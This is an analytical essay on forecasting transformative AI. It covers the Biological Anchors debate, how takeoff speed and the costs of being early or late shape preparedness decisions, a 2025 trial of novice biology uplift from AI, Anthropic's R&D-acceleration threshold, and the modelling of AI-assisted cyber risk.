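Better chess software has reduced the compute needed to reach a given standard and has also made higher standards reachable. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by Astral Codex Ten writer Scott Alexander, reprints a comment in which Paul Christiano says that a team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. But a team with 1995 software, he says, could hardly reach the 2015 standard on any realistic amount of hardware. In another reprinted comment, Mark Xu suggests that each algorithm improves with more compute only within a certain range, and that new algorithms help partly by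 extending that range. A forecaster who measured chess progress at the 1995 standard would find the fiftyfold reduction in compute but would miss that newer algorithms keep improving with compute beyond the range of older ones.

### The cheaper-route argument

Bio Anchors estimates when one known route to TAI will become affordable. In the passages that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra argues that leaving out the other routes should, by itself, make the forecast too late:

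1. Developers can produce TAI by scaling up a known method.
2. They will be able to afford this by some year.
3. By then, somebody will have built TAI by that route or by a cheaper one.

The argument resembles that of a traveller who knows of a bus that arrives at six. A train she hasn't heard of might get her there earlier and can't make her late, but she could still be late if the bus isn't running.

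The claim about cheaper routes is the strongest of the three. Even Yudkowsky, who rejects the whole method, accepts that researchers "buy where goods are cheapest and delivered earliest", as he writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a dialogue between himself and partly imaginary opponents. If companies overlook a cheaper route, they still have the known one. Other routes could delay TAI only by drawing resources away from the known route. If developers moved half their compute to a promising method that failed, they would lose 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about four months of progress at one order of magnitude a year.

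Being able to afford the compute may not be enough, as Cotra acknowledged. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply points out that language models were a lucky case, because people had already written the text that developers needed for training. Another commenter answers that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend a tenth of that to have 2,000 professionals build training material for five years. The first commenter replies that this works for translations or captioned videos, but that nobody knows what data would teach an AI a transformative task. If developers had the data only ten years after they could afford the compute, the supposed latest date would be ten years too early.

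### Does the known route work at all?

Yudkowsky's main objection is to the premise that scaling up a known method can produce TAI. He wrote in 2021 that if developers scaled up "the exact GPT architecture" to the size of a human brain, he mostly expected something like GPT-4 "but not much better". (GPT-4 didn't exist yet.)

He thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec graphed it in 1988 and predicted that supercomputers would match the human brain, at 10 trillion operations a second, by about 2010, and that human-level AI would follow. The computers arrived in 2008, but nobody knew how to turn them into human-level AI.

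Yudkowsky also checks Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against the past. If the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, AI methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Developers should then have been able to match any 2021 AI with 2006 methods and 50 times as much compute. Yudkowsky finds this absurd because nobody in 2006 could properly train networks of more than a few layers.

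Karnofsky replies that he doesn't expect the exact GPT design to work either. He thinks something not too far off is a strong contender, especially with decades more time for innovation. He calls a slightly modified version of the premise "tentative and probably true", whereas Yudkowsky had called the original tentative and probably false.

This makes the premise more believable but weakens the bound. Cotra's argument was attractive because it relied on a method researchers already had. If the method needs further inventions to work, the latest date depends on when somebody makes them, which the model doesn't estimate.

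Karnofsky also doubts that a new paradigm will dominate AI by 2040. When he wrote, deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade. Paradigms may have changed more often before 2012, but he suspects this was because the field was making less progress.

Yudkowsky's position had a weakness, which he raises through one of his imaginary opponents. If the known route might fail, 2050 could be too early, which makes it hard to see how he can also call 2050 predictably too late. He concedes "there's some justice to that" and splits his claim in two. The first part is that we can learn very little from the comparison with brains about when AGI will arrive. The second is that his own view of AI suggests it will come sooner than 2050.

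### Too late if current methods work, too early if they stall

Suppose current methods will produce AGI in exactly 20 years, if they can produce it at all. Suppose also that each year there is a fixed chance that somebody invents a new method that produces it at once. A forecaster who assumes that current methods suffice and ignores new ones will forecast 20 years. The table shows the average wait in each case, and how likely it must be that current methods can't produce AGI for the two errors to cancel out.

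| Yearly chance of a new method | Average wait if current methods suffice | Average wait if they stall | Chance of a stall at which 20 years is the correct average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 18 years | 100 years | 2 percent |
| 2 percent | 17 years | 50 years | 10 percent |
| 3 percent | 15 years | 33 years | 26 percent |
| 5 percent | 13 years | 20 years | 100 percent |

With a 2 percent yearly chance of a new method, the 20-year forecast is too late on average if the chance of a stall is below 10 percent, and too early if it is higher. The median, however, stays at 20 years unless the chance of a stall exceeds about 75 percent. So people who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about whether ignoring new paradigms makes the forecast too early, if one means the average and the other the median.

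The table assumes that a new method would work immediately on the available hardware, but such a method might need more compute than deep learning. Alexander considers this a strong reply to Yudkowsky because Moravec's forecast had already run into a similar problem. Moravec expected AI to need only enough computing power to run a brain, but deep learning turned out to need vastly more for training.

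Yudkowsky answers that knowledge usually reduces the computation needed. A researcher with no idea how to build a mind would have to rerun evolution, which would take perhaps 10⁴³ operations. Deep learning already needs far less, and he expects later methods to move closer to the computation needed to run a single brain. He admits he considers this a clever argument for people who insist on biological comparisons, not a good way to forecast. It gives a reason to expect new methods to need less computation, but it can't show how long researchers will take to find them.

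### Later but more sudden

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes predicts that current methods will stall and that language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI", based on a learning algorithm similar to the human brain's, which nobody has worked out yet.

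His main evidence is the brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and it evolved for life on the savannah, yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. He also thinks language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but not much further. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not invent a grammatical language, whereas children who grow up without one can, as deaf children did in Nicaragua.

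Byrnes guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away. Many people who expect it to come from language models predict it sooner. But Byrnes expects superintelligence within two years of the new method doing anything impressive, and possibly in the same week. He thinks this step might take no more than 30 person-years of research, whereas he says *AI 2027* has it taking millions. He also thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system.

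If he is right, a model that extends current methods gives a date that is too early and a pace of change that is much too slow. A government that relied on it might monitor the few companies with giant data centres, while tens of thousands of people could train the dangerous system.

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it. Byrnes grants that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly after people have overlooked them for years, but it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases.

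Progress might be gradual even with a new method. Developers could run an incomplete version faster, or in many copies, to make up for its weaknesses, so useful but limited AI would arrive well before superintelligence. Byrnes replies that something would then have to keep the AI from improving after it became impressive, and he can't see what. Language models did become more efficient over many years. In a note added in July 2026, he attributes this partly to their reliance on data and compute, and he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to share that reliance.

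The brain is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that researchers will find it all at once. Scientists who understood half of how the brain learns might build something half as useful, which would give people some warning.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) suggests a far smoother change. Companies would stay with language models as long as scaling them worked. If scaling stopped working, they would spend a few confused months trying alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and then progress would continue from the same point at about the same rate. On that view, a forecaster can extend the current trend even if current methods will stall.

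### Does uncertainty mean later?

People often reason that since nobody knows when AGI will come, it will probably come later than confident forecasts suggest. Yudkowsky gives this argument to a character called Humbali. Yudkowsky expects AGI well before 2050, while Open Philanthropy's forecast is centred on about 2050 and has higher *entropy*, meaning that its probability is spread more evenly over the possible dates. Humbali says that because Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards the higher-entropy forecast, and therefore towards a later date.

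Yudkowsky replies that this proves too much. A forecast with a median of 50,000 years is even more spread out, but it implies roughly a 99 percent chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali has to admit would be overconfident. So a very wide distribution can still imply a bold claim about the near future.

Widening a forecast need not move its median. Suppose a forecaster's median time until AGI is 10 years, and she gives an 80 percent chance that it takes between 5 and 20 years. She then decides she was overconfident and widens that range to between 2.5 and 40 years. If her distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is still 10 years. The average rises from about 12 years to 18, but the chance of AGI within five years also rises, from 10 percent to 26 percent, so someone who needs five years to prepare should be more worried.

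She should move her median if the possibilities she overlooked would mostly shift the date in one direction. If she gives a 20 percent chance to a stall lasting many decades and keeps her original forecast for the other 80 percent, the median rises to about 12 years. If she instead gives 20 percent to a cheaper route that would work within three years, the median falls to a little over 8 years.

A record of errors in one direction is also a good reason to move a forecast. Yudkowsky says he moves his own dates slightly later because events have tended to take longer than he guessed. Humbali's advice would suit someone certain that AGI will arrive next year, because nearly all the alternatives are later.

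Alexander describes a cruder version of the argument in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Alexander, 2023). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. He says people did this with AI timelines for years, treating ignorance about when AGI would arrive as a reason to believe it was far away.

He is mainly responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody could have foreseen the effects of fire or the printing press, and that the effects of AI are just as unforeseeable. Cowen concluded that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility" and that society should go ahead. Part of this is reasonable, because a long chain of argument can make people feel that they understand the future better than they do. But that is a reason to distrust confident predictions of safety as well as of disaster.

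Alexander proposes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, but that rule doesn't work for dates. Someone who gives 50 percent to AGI by 2030 and 50 percent to AGI by 2060 is claiming to be sure that it won't arrive in between.

### What had happened by 2026

In a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander looked back at the dispute and concluded that no paradigm-breaking shift had occurred. The nearest candidate was *test-time compute*, which lets a model reason at length before it answers and became important around 2024. He thinks it was too small to explain why Bio Anchors was wrong.

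Alexander nonetheless judged that Yudkowsky's reasoning for an earlier date was "basically on the mark". Yudkowsky had said that if AGI arrived around 2025 by a known method, Cotra's model must have been wrong about something else, and that if it took much longer, researchers would probably have found a better method. Alexander thinks the first possibility turned out to be right, because deep learning is producing results sooner than Cotra expected.

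Some readers think test-time compute was the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant, because it let developers improve their models without making them much larger. Others reply that long reasoning soon becomes expensive, so it can't replace the enormous growth in training compute. Test-time compute was at least a partial shift by Xu's standard, since it gave developers a new way to turn compute into better results. But it didn't replace deep learning, since the models that use it are still large neural networks.

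Yudkowsky's reasoning also leaves out the possibility that deep learning stalls before AGI and researchers then take decades to find a replacement. *A Bear Case* (2025) accepts the first part, predicting that AI will keep improving but that no known line of progress will lead to AGI.

Later results in mathematics are evidence against an early stall. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an AI model had resolved a problem open since 1939. In September, as Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, resolving one of the most famous problems in mathematics. These results are hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that language models can't get far beyond existing human knowledge.

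Proofs by language models are weaker evidence about Byrnes's other predictions, because a computer can check a proof, so developers can reward a model for finding a correct one. Byrnes's example of something language models will never do is start a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Building a company offers far fewer chances to check each step.

Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even sceptics of current methods shouldn't count on a long delay. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable breakthrough was a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

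t / (t + a).

| Size of the breakthrough that AGI needs | Years since the last one | 25 percent chance within | 50 percent chance within | 75 percent chance within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander stresses the 25 percent figures, which mean a sceptic should still take AGI around 2030 seriously. He doesn't expect applying a new method to add much delay, because companies already have the computing power. But the same formula gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years.

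He also calls Lindy's Law "a useful upper bound" on the wait, because the number of AI researchers is growing and AI will increasingly help them. This reasoning holds only if the added researchers and AI help outweigh any increase in the difficulty of the discoveries. The rule also gives probabilities rather than a limit. His list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967, and then nothing until 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1970 would have expected an even chance of another breakthrough by 1973.

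## From forecasts to risk estimates and decisions

AGI can catch people unprepared even if it arrives late. The danger depends on when AGI arrives, how fast AI improves just before then, and what people have done to prepare. A forecaster who chooses a late date out of caution has accounted only for the first of these factors.

In one hypothetical future, AGI arrives in 2045 after a one-year takeoff. In another, it arrives in 2038 after a five-year takeoff. In both, the first clear warning comes when takeoff begins, and governments then need two years to respond effectively.

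| | AGI in 2045, one-year takeoff | AGI in 2038, five-year takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First clear warning | 2044 | 2033 |
| Response ready | 2046 | 2035 |
| Margin | One year too late | Three years to spare |
| Time for work that starts in 2026 | 19 years | 12 years |

Governments that wait for a warning before acting are in more danger if AGI arrives in 2045 than if it arrives in 2038. But a research programme that starts in 2026 and takes 15 years would finish in 2041, which is in time for AGI in 2045 but three years too late for AGI in 2038.

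Better preparation could remove the difference. If governments wrote and rehearsed their plans in advance and could respond in nine months, they would be ready in both futures. If officials instead spent a year arguing about whether the warning was real, they would be two years late in the first future and still have two years to spare in the second.

If the chance of disaster is 10 percent when AGI arrives before the response is ready and 1 percent when it arrives afterwards (also invented numbers), the 2045 future is ten times as risky. But a slow takeoff has its own danger, because people spend longer with AI that is powerful but unreliable. If each year of takeoff adds a risk h, the total is roughly 10% + h for the fast takeoff and 1% + 5h for the slow one. The slow takeoff is safer only if h is below 2.25 percent.

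### Being early and being late have different costs

People who use a forecast to decide when to be ready can make two mistakes. They can be ready too early and pay for precautions that nobody needs yet, or too late and suffer the harm. If the cost of each mistake grows steadily with the number of years, the best target is the date at which

chance that AGI has arrived = cost of a year early / (cost of a year early + cost of a year late).

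For example, being a year too late might cause nine times as much loss as being a year too early. The formula then gives 10 percent. At the 10 percent date, waiting another year has a 90 percent chance of avoiding one unit of loss and a 10 percent chance of adding nine, so the expected reduction and increase are equal.

The next table applies this to the dates from Davidson's original takeoff simulations. Those dates are probably too late now, but they show how far apart the targets can be.

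| Decision | Cost of a year late compared with a year early | Chance that AGI has arrived | Target date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research, which is cheap to start early | 9 times | 10 percent | 2029 |
| A measure for which both mistakes cost the same | Equal | 50 percent | 2043 |
| A nationwide retraining scheme, which is expensive to run before anyone needs it | A quarter | 80 percent | 2070 |

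All three planners use the same forecast. If the forecaster moved every date ten years later to be cautious, the research would be ready in 2039, ten years after the best target. If the forecaster moved every date ten years earlier, the retraining scheme would start in 2060 and probably waste a lot of money. An early date protects the first planner and a late date protects the third, so the forecaster can't protect both by shifting the forecast.

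For a yes-or-no decision, the planner can compare the chance of harm with a break-even value, which is the cost of the measure divided by the loss it would prevent. A $2 billion measure that would prevent a $200 billion loss is worth paying for if the chance of that loss is above 1 percent. A $300 billion measure that would prevent a $600 billion loss needs a chance above 50 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance of AGI arriving early enough to cause either loss, a government should pay for the first measure but not the second.

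Some proposals have large downsides. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow the pace at which it improves AI. Someone who thinks a slowdown would sacrifice large benefits needs more confidence in an early date than someone who wants to fund a few more researchers. But if the loss is permanent, such as human extinction, even a measure with very large downsides can have a low break-even chance.

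### A laboratory trial with the models of 2025

Risk assessments also hold things fixed. One worry is that AI could help people with little training make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025, on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

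This doesn't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers later pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

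The design of the trial fixed several things that would vary outside it, and the resulting errors run in both directions.

| What the trial held fixed | What could differ outside it | Likely error in the estimated danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI models of mid-2025 | Later models are more capable | Too low |
| Users with four hours of training in AI | People get better at using AI, and developers build better tools | Too low |
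| Eight weeks of work | Someone could keep trying for a year | Too low |
| Safety filters switched off | Public versions refuse some requests | Too high |
| A fully equipped laboratory | A novice would have to set one up and obtain materials | Too high |

Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The age of the models is probably the most important limitation for assessing AI in late 2026. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, and its time horizon was less than a tenth of the longest that METR measured in November 2026. We can't infer from this gap how much more a newer model would help at a laboratory bench, where much of the skill is manual and visual. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

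AI makes a much larger difference when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. An assessor who used this result to estimate success in the laboratory would probably exaggerate the danger, but one who applied the 2025 laboratory result to every later model would be assuming that better AI gives novices no additional help.

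### Observed and expected acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the baseline pace and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

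A rule that counted only observed progress would in effect assume that the next models will speed up research no more than the last ones did. This status-quo assumption makes the rule take effect late. If the company needs nine months to confirm that its pace has doubled, it will make as much progress as it used to make in 18 months before the rule applies. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that it had failed to identify such an acceleration in the past.

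Even estimates of past progress depend on the analyst's assumptions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on assumptions about task difficulty, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how a cautious statement can mislead. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration. When the threshold is two, readers need to know how close the estimate is to it, and "less than two" could mean 1.97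 or 1.1.

In its defence, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls an earlier crossing plausible but agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR therefore thinks Anthropic understated the acceleration but judged the immediate danger correctly. The understatement matters more to people preparing for the next models.

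Assessments can also go out of date because they cover only certain models. Anthropic's February report applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. In November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider its new model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The next day, it announced that the company had met it. Both statements can be true because the first is about one model and the second is about the trend.

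Outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic doesn't say in its filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Forecasters also misjudge acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Still, a false alarm would do fairly little harm here. At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, do more security research and test its models' alignment systematically. These steps are useful even if the acceleration turns out smaller than it expects. The policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to taking alone. Those would need stronger evidence, because acting on a false alarm would do more harm.

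### Attackers and defenders

Cyber risk depends on how attackers and defenders respond to each other. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do.

In an invented example with the same four factors, 1,000 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 1 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The yearly loss is $10 million. AI then lets attackers make three times as many attempts and doubles their chance of success, while defenders use AI to find and fix weaknesses, which cuts that chance to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

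| Who uses the new AI | Yearly loss |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | $10 million |
| Attackers only | $60 million |
| Defenders only | $2.5 million |
| Both | $15 million |

An analyst who holds defenders fixed overestimates the risk by a factor of four, and one who holds attackers fixed underestimates it by a factor of six, though both could say they are assuming the status quo.

Timing also matters. If attackers get the new AI immediately and defenders need six months to put it to use, the first year's loss is $37.5 million. Holding defenders fixed gives the right answer for those six months, so a hospital can use that estimate when deciding whether to back up its records this week, but a government shouldn't use it to decide how much of its budget to spend on cyber defence over the next ten years. The loss could also exceed $60 million, because defenders who install new AI tools carelessly could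 give attackers new ways in.

### The case against stacking protective assumptions

Analysts who worry about underestimating a risk often choose a cautious value for every input. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser criticised American regulators for doing this. They argued that the safety margins compound, and that the resulting estimates shift attention and money from larger, better-understood hazards to poorly understood ones.

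Analysts can easily underestimate this compounding. An analyst might multiply three independent factors, setting each at a value it has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. If the factors are equally uncertain and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the true product has about a 1 in 450 chance of exceeding the analyst's result. With five factors, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,500, although the analyst may have wanted a chance of 1 in 20.

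Such margins also distort comparisons. Imagine an agency can prevent only one of two harms. Researchers understand the first well, so its protective estimate of $12 billion is close to its expected cost of $10 billion. The second has an expected cost of $3 billion but a protective estimate of $50 billion. If the agency ranks the harms by their protective estimates, it will prevent the second and give up $7 billion in expected benefits.

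Defenders of precaution have a good reply when the worst case is irreversible. A country can recover from a $50 billion loss, but nobody can learn from human extinction. They can add that an expected value depends on the model behind it, and a model of a new technology may omit the most dangerous mechanism. A generous margin gives some protection against that.

This supports having a margin, but not hiding one in every input. Much of the case for precaution is also compatible with using expected values, as long as the analyst counts the worst case at its full size. A 0.1 percent chance of a $100 trillion loss has an expected cost of $100 billion, far more than either harm in the example. Decision-makers who want more protection than that can add a single margin at the end, as European insurers do.

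### Reporting a forecast so that people can use it

A forecaster can state in which sense an assumption is conservative, which way it is likely to be wrong and whom that error would hurt, instead of just calling it conservative.

| Assumption | Sense | Likely error | Who should be careful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms improve more slowly than researchers have measured | Cautious in claim | AGI date too late | Someone deciding when to start safety research |
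| AGI needs as little compute as the evidence allows | Protective for people preparing for AGI | AGI date too early | Someone weighing an expensive measure |
| Defenders don't adapt to AI-assisted attacks | Status-quo, and protective for defenders | Losses too high | Someone comparing cyber risk with other risks |

If the direction of the error is unknown, the forecaster should write that down instead of guessing.

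The forecaster should then vary the inputs together, preserving the correlations between them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AGI comes early and a 20 percent chance that takeoff is fast. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 4 percent. But in Davidson's simulations, early AGI tended to come with fast takeoff. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 50 percent when AGI comes early, the chance of both is 10 percent. Multiplying the separate figures would then understate the chance of the most dangerous combination by more than half.

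One date can't serve every user, so a forecast should report several outputs from the same set of runs: early, median, and late dates, the length of takeoff, and the chance that a response of a given length comes too late. Davidson's published percentiles allow a rough estimate of that chance. Between 10 and 50 percent of takeoffs were shorter than two years with his original compute requirement for AGI, and more than half were with the lower requirement. For a government that needs two years from the start of takeoff to respond, those figures are more useful than the median dates of 2043 and 2033.

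Separate outputs also show what new evidence has changed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings about Anthropic led him to expect AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but made him only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. In an earlier version of the post, he explains that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without a severe shortage of compute for experiments. This counts against the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, though a shortage could still slow progress later.

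Assessors should also name the models a risk assessment covers and state what would require a new assessment. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last laboratory session. At the doubling time METR estimated in November 2026, AI's time horizon more than triples in six months, so assessors need to plan the next trial before they publish the results of the last one.
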